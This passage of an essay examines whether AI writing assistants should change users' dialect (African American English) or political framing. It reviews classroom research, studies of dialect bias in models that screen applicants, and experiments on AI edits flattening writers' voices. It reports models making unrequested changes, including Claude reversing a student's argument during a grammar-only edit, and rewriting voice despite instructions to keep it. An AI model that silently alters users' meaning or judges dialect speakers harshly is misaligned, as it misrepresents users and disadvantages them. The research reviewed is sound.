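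Teachers in another group, whose approach Piestrup called "Black Artful", used rhythmic play, explained differences in vocabulary and trained the children to hear the sounds of Standard English. Their pupils read better overall. Across the study, children who used more AAE tended to read worse, but those who used the most AAE in the Artful classes read about as well as those who used the least in the Interrupting classes.

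This is what Delpit would predict, since she warned that constant correction makes people stop talking. But Piestrup didn't assign teachers to methods, and a teacher who constantly interrupts a six-year-old may be a poor teacher in other ways too. *Dialect Readers Revisited* (Rickford and Rickford, 1995) reports a similar but smaller observation, made later by some Stanford students. They visited a junior high classroom where the teacher constantly corrected pupils' language and noticed no active participation, while pupils in a classroom that allowed AAE seemed more engaged.

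Contrastive analysis, the side-by-side method that Wheeler and Swords recommend, looks much better. Hanni Taylor (1989) tried it at Aurora University, near Chicago, with inner-city students who used many AAE features in their essays. One group had ordinary English teaching that never mentioned AAE, and the other compared AAE with standard English point by point. Rickford reports that after eleven weeks the second group used 59% fewer AAE features in their writing, while the first used 8.5% more. The contrastive group dropped the -s in phrases like "he walks" 91.7% less often than before, and the other group 11% less often.

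Those are big differences, but Taylor ran the experiment on her own students. Counting AAE features also doesn't show whether the essays got better, because a student can lower the count by writing short, safe sentences.

Taylor's experiment also doesn't show which part of the lesson was effective. Howard Fogel tried to find out in his dissertation, *Teaching New Dialect Forms* (1996), which he and his adviser, Linnea Ehri, published as an article in 2000. He randomly assigned twelve third- and fourth-grade classes in Connecticut to three kinds of lesson, then analysed the work of 89 Black children who often used AAE forms. In the first kind, the teacher read two Standard English stories aloud. The second added a worksheet explaining six rules, such as when a verb takes an -s. The third included the stories and the worksheet, and then the children rewrote seven AAE sentences in Standard English,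 with the teacher going over each sentence before they started the next.

| Lesson | Forms translated correctly, before | Forms translated correctly, after | Standard forms in own writing | Average words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 29% | 31% | 59% | 128 |
| Stories and rules | 31% | 29% | 59% | 94 |
| Stories, rules and practice | 35% | 54% | 74% | 144 |

The children learned almost nothing from hearing Standard English or its rules. Those who got the rules without practice also wrote the least. Fogel suggests this may be because they knew which forms were being tested but couldn't yet use them. Children who practiced did better, but they still got only about half the translations right, and on the possessive -s, as in "Bob's friend", they did no better than those who had only the rules. The training lasted only an hour, and AFT's *Teaching Reading to African American Children*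 warns that children need more instruction and practice the further their speech is from written English. Fogel also tested the children immediately afterward, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

He also asked the children how confident they were about writing correct sentences. Most were very confident but had little reason to be. In the practice group, average confidence fell from 83 out of 100 to 77 after the lesson and returned to 83 by the end of the session. This is mildly reassuring about how correction affects children, though their ratings of their own grammar don't measure whether they felt ashamed of their families.

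Adults seem to get more out of an explanation. In a companion experiment, Fogel taught AAE grammar to 73 trainee teachers, most of whom knew little about it. Afterwards, those who had only read stories in AAE translated 44% of the test forms correctly. Those who had also read the rules translated 79% correctly, and practice raised this only to 84%. Practice made more difference when the trainees wrote their own stories. The trainees were graduate students who had been told to look out for the forms, so they were unusually ready to learn. Still, the result suggests that an adult who wants to write "their parents" may need only one sentence of explanation.

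It's less clear that learning Standard English helps people with anything else. *On the Dialect Question and Reading* describes an experiment by Rentel and Kennedy in which children trained in standard speech read no better than children who weren't. But *African American English Speaking Students* supports the idea that AAE-speaking pupils who learn to use Standard English for reading and writing outperform those who don't. However, children who read well also see more Standard English in books, so they may learn it because they read well.

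### Starting with the dialect

If correction puts children off reading, a school could begin with books in their own dialect. The Bridge readers, which Houghton Mifflin published in 1977, started with stories in AAE, moved to an intermediate version and finished in Standard English. Simpkins and Simpkins (1981) reported a four-month trial with 540 pupils in grades 7 to 12. The 417 who used Bridge gained 6.2 months in reading, while the 123 in ordinary remedial lessons gained 1.6. The publisher dropped the series anyway. According to Gary Simpkins, one of its creators, the series was losing money and drawing steady criticism from columnists and educators.

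Simpkins and Simpkins were evaluating their own product, and Bridge differed from ordinary lessons in more than grammar. It came with a cassette on which a young man talked to the pupils in AAE and made fun of "jive" reading programs. Some pupils may have read more because the material didn't bore them. Several experiments in the early 1970s found that stories in AAE made no difference, though Rickford points out that those experiments lasted only a session or so, sometimes half an hour.

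Later tests with the Bridge stories contradicted each other. Rickford and Rickford describe one in which twenty seventh-graders got 94% of the comprehension questions right on the AAE version of a story and 72% on the standard version. When they repeated it with sixteen sixth-graders, the scores for the same story were 46% in AAE and 90% in Standard English. Experiments with so few children are unreliable. In the repeat, some of the best readers happened to get the standard version, and the AAE stories always came second, when the children may have been tired.

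The children also disagreed about which dialect they wanted to read. In another of the Rickfords' small tests, a nine-year-old boy preferred the AAE story because "that's the way I like to talk". A girl of the same age found the idea of AAE in school readers strange and said, "I'd like to speak clearer."

Samantha Finkelstein and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Culturally Congruent Educational Technologies on Student Achievement*, tried something similar with software. Third-graders who spoke AAE worked on science with a virtual "distant peer", a character that talked like another child. The character used one of three dialect patterns, and the children did best at science when it used AAE throughout. This is good evidence that software needn't use Standard English to teach AAE speakers well. But the children were learning science, so the experiment can't show that hearing AAE helps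 anyone write Standard English. Adults may also react differently if a company's letter-writing tool repeats AAE phrases such as "they parents" back to them.

### Why learners' errors are different

Many more researchers have studied correction with people learning a second language, but their results may not apply to speakers of AAE. A learner who writes "I am agree" is aiming at a form they haven't mastered, so a correction gives them information they lack, whereas someone who grew up saying "they parents" is using a form they have mastered.

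Speakers of African American English usually know the standard form as well. Rickford reprints figures from Walt Wolfram's 1969 study of Detroit, in which lower-working-class speakers left off the possessive -s 27% of the time and the -s in verbs like "he walks" 71% of the time. They used the standard forms the rest of the time, so they already knew them. When an assistant corrects someone who knows both forms, it mostly tells them which one certain readers prefer.

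Correction is less reliable than most people assume, even for learners. Truscott (1996), in *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar. He thought the research showed no real benefit, because people acquire grammar gradually and correction can't speed that up. He also thought correction did harm, since students dislike it and start writing shorter, simpler sentences to avoid it. The children in Fogel's study who were given rules but no practice behaved a little like this.

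Dana Ferris replied in 1999 that Truscott had treated good and bad correction alike, and that clear, selective correction helps at least some students, most of whom want it. Later evidence mostly supports her. Kang and Han combined 21 studies in *The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving Second Language Written Accuracy* (2015) and found a moderate benefit, which varied with the learners' proficiency, the setting and the type of writing.

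An experiment in Truscott and Hsu's *Error Correction, Revision, and Learning* (2008) is closer to the cover letter. Graduate students in Taiwan wrote a story and then revised it, half of them with their errors underlined. The students who got the underlining fixed far more errors when revising, but when everyone wrote a new story a week later, the two groups had improved by the same amount.

A recast is gentler than underlining, but people often don't respond to it. In *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997), Roy Lyster and Leila Ranta analysed about eighteen hours of lessons in four French immersion classrooms, where English-speaking children in Canada learned school subjects in French. More than half of the teachers' corrections were recasts. The children responded to only 31% of these, and repaired the error after 18%. When the teacher prompted them to supply the right form, they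 nearly always responded.

A child who doesn't respond to a recast may still have noticed it, so Lyster and Ranta's figures probably understate the effect of recasts. But teachers also repeat children's sentences just to show that they have understood, and a recast sounds much like that. An AAE speaker would find a recast from an assistant even harder to spot. An applicant whose assistant answers with "their parents" will probably take it as ordinary Standard English, which most of the software they use is written in.

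### What it costs to sound like yourself

People do penalise AAE, and the case for Standard English depends more on that than on whether correction teaches anything. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment, by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in which one man phoned the same landlords in Standard English, AAE and Chicano English. In mostly white areas he got far fewer appointments when he used AAE or Chicano English. Massey and Lundy (2001) varied the race, class and sex of callers and found that white middle-class callers did best and Black women who spoke AAE did worst.

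Purnell and his co-authors also found that listeners could identify a speaker's race from a single word more often than chance. So the landlords may have rejected a caller because he sounded Black or Mexican American, not because of his grammar. In that case, using standard grammar in the same accent might not have helped him much. It might help more in a letter, where the reader can't hear an accent.

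Two other experiments separate race from dialect. In the first, which Frederick Williams reported in 1976, trainee teachers watched videos of children and rated how standard their speech was. They gave the same soundtrack a lower rating when the child on screen was Black or Mexican American than when the child was white. This supports Flores and Rosa's argument that people hear racialised speakers as deficient whatever they say. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, in which listeners heard a Black speaker give an alibi. They thought the speaker sounded more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy in AAE than in Standard English. Race was the same both times, so the dialect itself made listeners judge the speaker more harshly.

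None of these researchers sent employers two versions of a cover letter that differed only in the use of "they parents", so the size of the penalty for that phrase is a guess.

### When the reader is a machine

Some employers now use language models to screen applications, and researchers can test these models much more easily than employers. Hofmann and colleagues gave twelve models, up to GPT-4, pairs of texts in African American English (AAE) and Standard English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When asked directly about African Americans, it favoured words like "passionate" and "intelligent". The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs.

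Hofmann and colleagues then tested eight features of AAE separately, including the applicant's unstressed "been". Each brought out the stereotypes, and texts with more of the features did so more strongly. Other departures from Standard English couldn't account for the effect, so it wasn't just a dislike of nonstandard writing.

These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short self-introductions written in both dialects. All 19 judged the AAE writer hireable less often, by about 30 percentage points on average. They called the AAE version professional 77 points less often. The professionalism judgement could be defended as an accurate report of office conventions, but the hireability judgement is harder to defend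 because both versions contained the same facts about the person.

Törnberg also swapped the names in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by about 3 points. Developers may have trained their models so hard against the most easily detected kind of discrimination that they overcorrected. A model might therefore mark an applicant down heavily for writing "they parents" but not at all for the name at the top of the letter. This is a better argument for Standard English than any in Delpit, at least when the reader is a machine. But the same models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, which weakens the argument.

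The 30-point gap probably overstates the harm done by the applicant's two phrases. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions and wrote many AAE features into them, such as habitual "be", "ain't" and "gon'". But recruiters compare candidates, and that seems to increase the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects grew when the models saw both versions together, and grew again when the prompt named the dialects. However, a real shortlist wouldn't contain two versions of the same letter, and the models tested were mostly small or older ones.

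Other tests give weaker results. Abdullah and Orji measured how likely ten open models were to attach various adjectives to a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. AAE made the models more likely to choose negative adjectives, but the effect was only modestly larger than that of swapping "likes red" for "likes blue". The models were more likely to describe AAE speakers as both "dirty" and "clean" roommates, which suggests that unfamiliar text partly confused them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also found that translating a tweet into Standard English changed the mood models assigned to it in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

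Newer models won't necessarily be fairer. Abdullah and Orji cite a comparison in which GPT-4 understood nonstandard varieties better than its predecessor but stereotyped their speakers more. However, a developer can measure this prejudice in its own model and train against it, which nobody can do with a landlord's prejudice. A company that sells both the screening software and the writing assistant should fix the screening software before it uses the assistant to change how applicants sound.

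### Adults who didn't ask for a lesson

An applicant learns nothing when an assistant rewrites their text without explaining the changes. The children in Fogel's classes heard whole stories in Standard English and learned almost nothing from them, even though they knew they were in a lesson. The methods that worked, in his classes and in Taylor's, involved showing students the two dialects side by side and telling them what they were comparing. An assistant would have to do the same to teach the applicant.

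The better argument for changing the letter is that Standard English would spare the applicant a penalty, even if the assistant wrote it and the applicant learned nothing. But the assistant could also spare them the penalty by flagging the wording and offering a second version. Fogel's trainee teachers did well after a short explanation, and the applicant would only need to accept or decline the change, not apply the rule themselves. The evidence on penalties would justify a silent rewrite only if applicants couldn't be trusted with that choice, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they can't.

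The evidence of harm is also weaker for flagging something once than for constant correction. The children in Piestrup's study went quiet because a teacher kept stopping them in front of the class while they were learning to read. An adult whose assistant flags something in every message could similarly start writing less, or let the assistant write everything.

A developer could learn more from a fairly simple experiment than from another test on tweets. The developer could recruit job applicants as volunteers, randomly assign each one an assistant that leaves their dialect alone, flags it once, or rewrites it with a note, and then count how many interviews each group gets. A month later, the developer should also ask the applicants which assistant they would have chosen.

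## What AI editing does to a writer's voice

Someone who asks an assistant to cut a letter to 80 words expects the same letter, only shorter. Researchers have compared many texts before and after language models edited them, and the models often change more than the length. The researchers did not count dialect forms such as "they parents", and the texts were mostly student essays, personal stories and pieces such as wedding vows. The results therefore mainly concern style and apply to dialect only indirectly.

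### Small requests and large edits

One experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared AI revisions of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions. University students wrote the essays, about self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to three small commercial models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and asked for several kinds of revision.

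They made the comparison with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which act as coordinates that place texts with similar content near each other. An essay about self-driving cars is close to other essays on the subject and far from a recipe. A very light edit barely changes an essay's position. The researchers reduced the coordinates to two to draw each revision as an arrow on a map.

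The students' arrows were short and pointed in all directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a region of the map where none of the students' essays had been. The models also cut pronouns by about a third to three-fifths in most kinds of revision and added many adjectives. Students revising their own work usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

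Abdulhai and colleagues report large shifts even for "minimal edits", but they used that label for a prompt to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which allows far more than minimal changes. Their grammar-only prompt is a fairer test of light editing, and it produced much smaller shifts. On one embedding model, GPT-5 mini and Gemini moved essays by 0.04 to 0.05 when asked to revise for grammar, and by 0.24 to 0.35 under the "minimal edits" prompt.

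Grammar edits also changed essays more when the prompt included the expert's comments. On a second embedding model, whose distances aren't comparable with the first's, these edits moved essays by about 0.01 without the comments and 0.03 to 0.04 with them. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Models seem to keep to a narrow request fairly well when nothing else in the prompt calls for more changes. "Cut this to 80 words" is harder to classify because it's a narrow request that still requires some rewording.

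Average distances can hide a bad edit. This is part of one student's conclusion before and after Claude edited it for grammar:

| Student's draft | Claude's grammar edit |
|---|---|
| "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready" | "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready" |

The student's grammar was already correct. Claude replaced the informal "perks" and "cons", deleted "perhaps", and swapped the two sides of the comparison. In the edited version, America is not ready for self-driving cars because their drawbacks are too small. Claude also added a point about production costs near this passage. The researchers chose this example because it is striking, and larger and newer models probably make such mistakes less often. But a student who had asked only for help with grammar would have had little reason to recheck the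 argument.

Other edits only made the writing duller. One student had compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the essay, Gemini dropped the reference and opened with "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement".

### Asking a model to keep your voice

A user who dislikes this can tell the model to leave their voice alone. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tests how well that works on 300 first-person stories, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third just to rewrite it. Across the 2,700 rewrites, van Nuenen measured 13 features of style,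 such as contractions, commas, word length and how often the narrator uses words like "I" and "my".

When simply asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. Dashes appeared in 26% of the original stories and 72% of the rewrites. In one story, someone who has just been through a break-up writes "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 changed this to "I cannot stop crying", which is good English but hardly anyone writes that way while crying.

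Taking the word "improve" out of the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 on a scale that compares each change with how much texts normally vary. Statisticians conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Most of the measurements (85%) still moved in the same direction as before. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, which GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly overcorrected.

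The request did more to limit what the models added than what they removed. It roughly halved the effects on emotional vocabulary and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Function words are the small grammatical words that hold a sentence together, including both of the applicant's forms, "been" and "they". Van Nuenen counted how many of these words the texts contained, not which ones, so this is only a hint that dialect might be hard to protect by asking.

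Asking Claude to preserve a writer's voice sometimes backfired. One narrator described messaging a stranger online who had changed their name to "disgusting trash". To that passage, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers." It seems to have taken "voice" to mean a more literary voice. Across the collection, Claude's rewrites were more similar to each other when the prompt asked for the author's voice than when it didn't, which is roughly the opposite of what a user would want.

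The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the request. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when asked only to improve them (0.60) than Claude (0.93) or Gemini (0.97) did when asked to preserve the voice. Developers can evidently train a model to make smaller changes when it edits.

However, somebody who asks a model to improve a story has asked for changes, so most of the changes van Nuenen found weren't strictly unrequested. Those made under the voice-preserving prompt come closest, because the user told the model what to leave alone and it changed that anyway.

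### Did the meaning change?

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that language models alter what people mean, while Van Nuenen concludes that the rewritten stories mostly kept their meaning. These findings seem to contradict each other, especially since both used the same embedding model, MiniLM, for at least part of their evidence.

Van Nuenen compared each rewrite with its original and got average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 means the embedding model represents both texts identically. Randomly paired stories scored 0.22. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions with the writers' own, which had changed the essays much less. So the two studies mainly disagree about what to measure a rewrite against. A rewritten story about a break-up is still about the break-up, so it will seem nearly identical to the original if the baseline is a random story about a road trip, but it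 may seem drastically different if the baseline is the writer's own light revision.

Neither comparison shows whether the meaning survived. An embedding combines topic, wording and tone, so an essay's embedding can change a lot because the prose became stuffier, even if every claim is intact. It can also change very little when the essay loses its argument. The two versions of the self-driving-car conclusion, for example, share a subject and most of their words, although one reverses the other's comparison. Changing "they parents" to "their parents" would barely affect a cover letter's embedding, whatever the change meant to the applicant.

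The kind of writing probably matters too. A careless edit can reverse an argument's conclusion, while a story can lose its contractions and still describe the same events. But van Nuenen also found that narrators explained those events differently after editing, with fewer words like "because" and more phrases like "looking back", as if they had already made sense of what happened to them. Someone who is still crying may not have done that yet. Whether this is a change of meaning or of style depends partly on how those terms are defined.

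A more direct test would be to ask writers whether they would still sign the edited text. On the present evidence, models usually keep the subject and the events, occasionally badly distort a claim, and change the tone most of the time.

### Whether writers notice, and whether they mind

In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, a chat window with GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. The other 45 wrote alone. Twenty-eight of the 55 either didn't use the model or used it lightly, mostly for information or advice. The rest let it write much of the essay.

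Compared with people who wrote alone, the heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. Their essays were also 69% more likely to take no side on the question, at least by GPT-4o's classification. The light users' essays and ratings looked much like those of the people who wrote alone.

Participants chose how heavily to use the model, and only access to it was randomly assigned, so the difference between heavy and light users doesn't establish that heavy use takes away people's voice and opinions or that light use is harmless. People with no strong views about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and they might have written a noncommittal essay anyway. To show that heavy use causes the difference, the researchers would have to assign some people to use the model heavily, or compare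 everyone who had access with everyone who didn't.

The loss of voice is easy to believe, since a model wrote much of the text. It's more interesting that people noticed the loss and were still satisfied. But they were paid eight dollars to write on a subject they hadn't chosen, and they may care more about a letter they have to sign and defend in an interview.

People may stop noticing AI's effect on their voice once they have edited the model's text themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed writing by 81 people on tasks in which they thought personal style mattered, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants did some of the tasks alone. For others, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited it to sound like themselves.

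The researchers scored the results with a different kind of embedding, which places texts by the same author close together whatever they are about. By this measure, editing moved the drafts toward each writer's own style and away from the model's. One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added British spellings or religious language, or replaced "cozy" with "comfortable". But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the writer's. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to what the same person had written alone.

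The participants, however, judged their edited drafts to be just as true to their own style as the texts they had written without help. When asked how they would like to do this kind of writing in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit a model's draft, 20 preferred to write alone, and 3 would use the draft unedited.

Either people overrate how well they have made a draft their own, or the measure picks up habits they don't think of as part of their voice. Baumler and colleagues take both explanations seriously. Someone might care a lot about the phrase "an amazing man" and not at all about how they use commas. Each person's style was also estimated from only a couple of short texts, on different subjects from the edited drafts. If a person's voice is whatever they recognise as theirs, the participants mostly succeeded. But the person hearing the vows also knows how the speaker talks, and the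 researchers didn't ask any listeners.

In both experiments, people knew that a model had written the text, and Baumler's participants were looking for things to change. The applicant, who wrote the letter and expects to see their own words, is in a worse position to spot a change.

### Which writers get moved furthest

If models pull everyone toward the same kind of prose, people who already write that way will hardly notice. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. All wrote in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. As they typed, just over half saw suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words, which they could accept with one key or ignore.

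With AI suggestions, the Indian and American essays became more alike, and their average similarity on an embedding measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Indian writers moved further toward the Americans' unaided style than Americans moved toward the Indians', with effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12. Both effects are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because Agarwal and colleagues treated thousands of essay pairs as independent, although all of them came from the same 118 people.

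The emails are stronger evidence that AI suggestions affect a writer's voice. A simple program that guessed whether an Indian or an American had written an email was right 83% of the time when the writers had no suggestions and 60% of the time when they did. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The emails didn't mention things like pizza or Diwali that could reveal the writer's nationality, so the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the fall among the Indian writers was not statistically significant.

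One Indian participant, writing alone, described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi, light earthen lamps and set off crackers for at least four days. Another, writing with suggestions, liked it for "the lights and sweets" and called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The second description also fits Christmas, the first festival GPT-4o suggested to everyone. Similarly, a description of biryani written alone gave a Malabar recipe with nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with suggestions mentioned "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these pairs, and two people can describe a festival differently for many reasons, but the pairs give some idea of what a change from 0.48 to 0.54 might involve.

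Participants were free to ignore the AI's suggestions, and they passed over nearly nine in ten. Yet the suggestions they accepted supplied about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays. Most rejections came within half a second, probably because people were in the middle of typing, so rejecting a suggestion often didn't involve much thought either.

Van Nuenen's stories show a similar pattern. The models removed contractions most heavily from transcripts of people talking and hardly at all from written recollections, which were already closer to the models' usual style. An AAE speaker's letter is probably further from that style than most, but these experiments didn't test that.

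### What Black users say they want

The interviews in *Should AI Mimic People?* suggest that the same person can want two different things from a writing tool. Basoah and colleagues talked to 13 Black Americans about tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT, and watched them use some. One, a portfolio manager, said that you go to Grammarly when you want to "sound a little bit more intelligent". But she also said "it wasn't built for us" about autocorrect, which kept trying to turn "fleek" into "flake".

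Many participants valued help with professional writing. One thought a text generator could help people get job applications past automated screening and give them a chance at the job. Delpit made much the same case for Standard English. But participants resented corrections they didn't want. Autocorrect changed their slang in messages to friends, and word processors underlined their names as spelling mistakes. One man worried that children would grow up thinking the software's way of speaking was the only way.

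Flagging a word can do harm even when it leaves the text unchanged. The participants hated the red underlining, and one woman said it made her self-conscious about using a word even when she knew she had spelled it correctly. The line comes with no explanation, and it marks someone's surname in the same way as a typo. A sentence about what some employers expect is more respectful, at least if the assistant includes it only once.

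The 13 participants were mostly graduates under 35 who already used these tools, and the lead researcher recruited them partly through his own social networks, so the study can't show how common these feelings are. But whether participants wanted help with Standard English depended on the occasion, which suggests that asking whether Black users want such help is too crude.

They also disagreed about whether an assistant should use AAE itself. Some thought it would make the tools more inclusive. But when ChatGPT continued a story one woman had written as if texting her best friend, she called the attempt "almost disrespectful" and said it sounded like a film from the 1970s.

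A larger experiment found more support for her side. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 Black Americans who used AAE. Each watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One assistant offered help in Standard English and the other in AAE. The roughly 400 people who recognised the AAE favoured the Standard English assistant on most measures. They preferred it, trusted it a little more, found it less frustrating and took its suggestions very slightly more often.

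The comments were more mixed than the averages. One participant said of the AAE assistant, "Her answers felt more like me talking," while another said it "sounds like a joke". Some objected to a company's software using the dialect at all, especially if nobody who built it was Black. The 2020 committee of Black scholars had similarly objected to outsiders profiting from AAE. A few participants had absorbed the idea that AAE isn't proper English. In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of queer slang showed no clear preference between an assistant that used their slang and one that didn't, so the AAE speakers weren't simply reacting to informality.

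Basoah and colleagues tested canned phrases that GPT-4 had translated into AAE, attached to a quiz in which the assistants never gave a real answer. A fluent assistant might do better, particularly in a relaxed conversation. For now, it is probably safest for an assistant to answer the applicant in Standard English unless they ask for something else. That doesn't mean the applicant wants their own letter changed, just as someone who likes a bank clerk to speak formally may not want the clerk to correct how they talk.

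### A slight push on a billion writers

More than a billion people use language models every week, and writing is among the most common uses. Even if all of them were content with every edit, the edits together could still harm the language, because each person judges only how an edit affects the text in front of them.

Peer review offers a small example. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at 9,000 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference in 2026, each of which had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a language model. The human reviewers were more likely to comment on how clear the writing was, while the models' reviews more often discussed whether others could reproduce the work. Any one of the models' reviews might be reasonable, and the person who submitted it may have been pleased with it. But if every reviewer used a model, authors would hear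 less about how clear their writing is.

A little arithmetic shows how small edits add up. Give each writer a score, x, for some feature of style, and let m be the score toward which the assistant pulls everyone. If each edit moves a text by a fraction, a, of the distance to m, then:

new score = x + a(m − x)

In van Nuenen's experiment, Claude's plain rewrites were on average 9% closer to the centre of their group than the originals. The gap between any two writers shrinks by the same fraction, so at that rate two writers who start 100 points apart end up 91 points apart, and neither is likely to notice. But people also learn to write from what they read. If they learn from edited prose, and assistants then edit what they write, the gap falls to 39 points after ten rounds.

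Real language won't lose variety this predictably, because people invent new expressions all the time, partly to avoid sounding like everybody else, and plenty of writing is done without an assistant. But the calculation shows why a change too small for any individual to object to can matter once it is made to everybody's writing. Human editors, like teachers, do less harm of this kind because each has a different m. Switching to another assistant may not restore the variety, since models from three rival companies pushed all 13 of van Nuenen's features in the same direction. This is probably because their developers train them to write what most judges like.

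The size of each change is a(m − x), so an applicant whose writing is far from m loses a good deal of their voice, while a banker whose emails are already close to m loses almost none. This fits what happened to the Indian writers and to the transcripts of speech. People who already write close to m are therefore the best placed to call the edits harmless, because the edits hardly change their writing.

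Some convergence is useful. A Scot and a New Zealander can read each other's emails because earlier generations settled on a standard, and someone who shares Delpit's priorities might gladly accept less variety if it helped more people get jobs. Requested edits also make writing more uniform, but refusing them to preserve variety in the language would sacrifice the applicant's interests to everyone else's. That is also why it was hard to tell applicants to keep "they parents" on principle. Unrequested edits are easier to give up, because a developer can stop its assistant from making them without denying users anything they asked for.

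## When the objection is to a user's framing

Suppose someone writes to the local newspaper that the city "is housing illegal aliens in a hotel while my rent goes up", and asks an assistant to cut the letter to 150 words. If the assistant also changes "illegal aliens" to "undocumented immigrants", the letter expresses a different view. The original phrase presents the hotel's guests as people who broke the law, and the replacement presents them as people who lack papers. Readers might think the writer supports housing them there and find the complaint about rent odd. Changing "they parents" to "their parents" in a cover letter doesn't alter the meaning in this way, because the employer still learns that parents trust the applicant.

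The reverse edit is just as bad. A volunteer who cooks at the hotel and writes "undocumented immigrants" would be horrified to see "illegal aliens" published under her name in the newspaper.

Delpit's case for Standard English doesn't apply to framing. An applicant can make more or less the same claims in either dialect, but few people can say what they think in their opponents' vocabulary. The case against paternalism doesn't fully apply either, because it is an argument for letting people control their own affairs, and a letter about other people can hurt those people. A writer's framing therefore deserves more protection than their grammar in some cases and less in others, depending on the objection.

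### Political terms

The United States government has gone back and forth over the word "alien". KEYT's *US immigration agencies ordered to end use of terms ‘alien’ and ‘assimilation’* describes 2021 memos in which the heads of two immigration agencies told staff to replace "illegal alien" with "undocumented noncitizen" or "undocumented individual". One of them argued that the new words would confer dignity on people in custody. In January 2025, one of the agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, went back to the old term. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump administration resumes using the word alien to describe noncitizens* records the same reversal at the White House and many other agencies. Axios (2025) reports that immigration advocates find "alien" offensive, while people who want less immigration defend it as the word used in the Immigration and Nationality Act. When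 the Library of Congress decided in 2016 to drop "Illegal aliens" as a subject heading in its catalogue, Republicans in Congress tried to stop it.

Both sides have reasons for their term, and an assistant that swaps one for the other commits the user to a side they may oppose. A developer could have the assistant use a compromise term, such as "unauthorised immigrants", which is reasonable when the assistant is writing an encyclopedia entry. In a user's letter to the editor, though, that change removes the opinion the user wrote the letter to express.

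The assistant still has to call these people something. Repeating "illegal aliens" may sound like agreement, and answering with "undocumented immigrants" is a recast, which the user will probably notice in this case. The assistant can usually write "the people in the hotel" instead.

Sometimes the setting determines which term to use. A lawyer quoting the Act has to write "alien" because the statute defines that word, and changing it would introduce an error. An ICE press officer who wrote "noncitizen" in February 2025 might have been glad to hear that the agency's guidance had changed. An assistant that mentions this is commenting on the audience, without implying that either word is better.

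An edit that leaves the famous terms alone can still be slanted. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that models nudged texts in favour of gun control and against atheism, even when instructed to preserve the writer's meaning.

### False claims built into the wording

Suppose the letter also calls the mayor, Dana Hale, a "convicted fraudster", but a court acquitted her. "Convicted" is a factual claim, unlike "crooked", which is an opinion the writer may hold whatever the court decided. The writer probably doesn't want to publish an error, and the newspaper may reject the letter because of it. Hale's reputation matters too, and an assistant that points out the error to protect it isn't trying to run the writer's life.

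If a user describes someone as "convicted" and the assistant believes the conviction was overturned, the assistant should flag the word but leave it in place. Its information may be out of date, since an appeal court could have restored the conviction last week. And if it silently deletes the word, the user will keep using it elsewhere.

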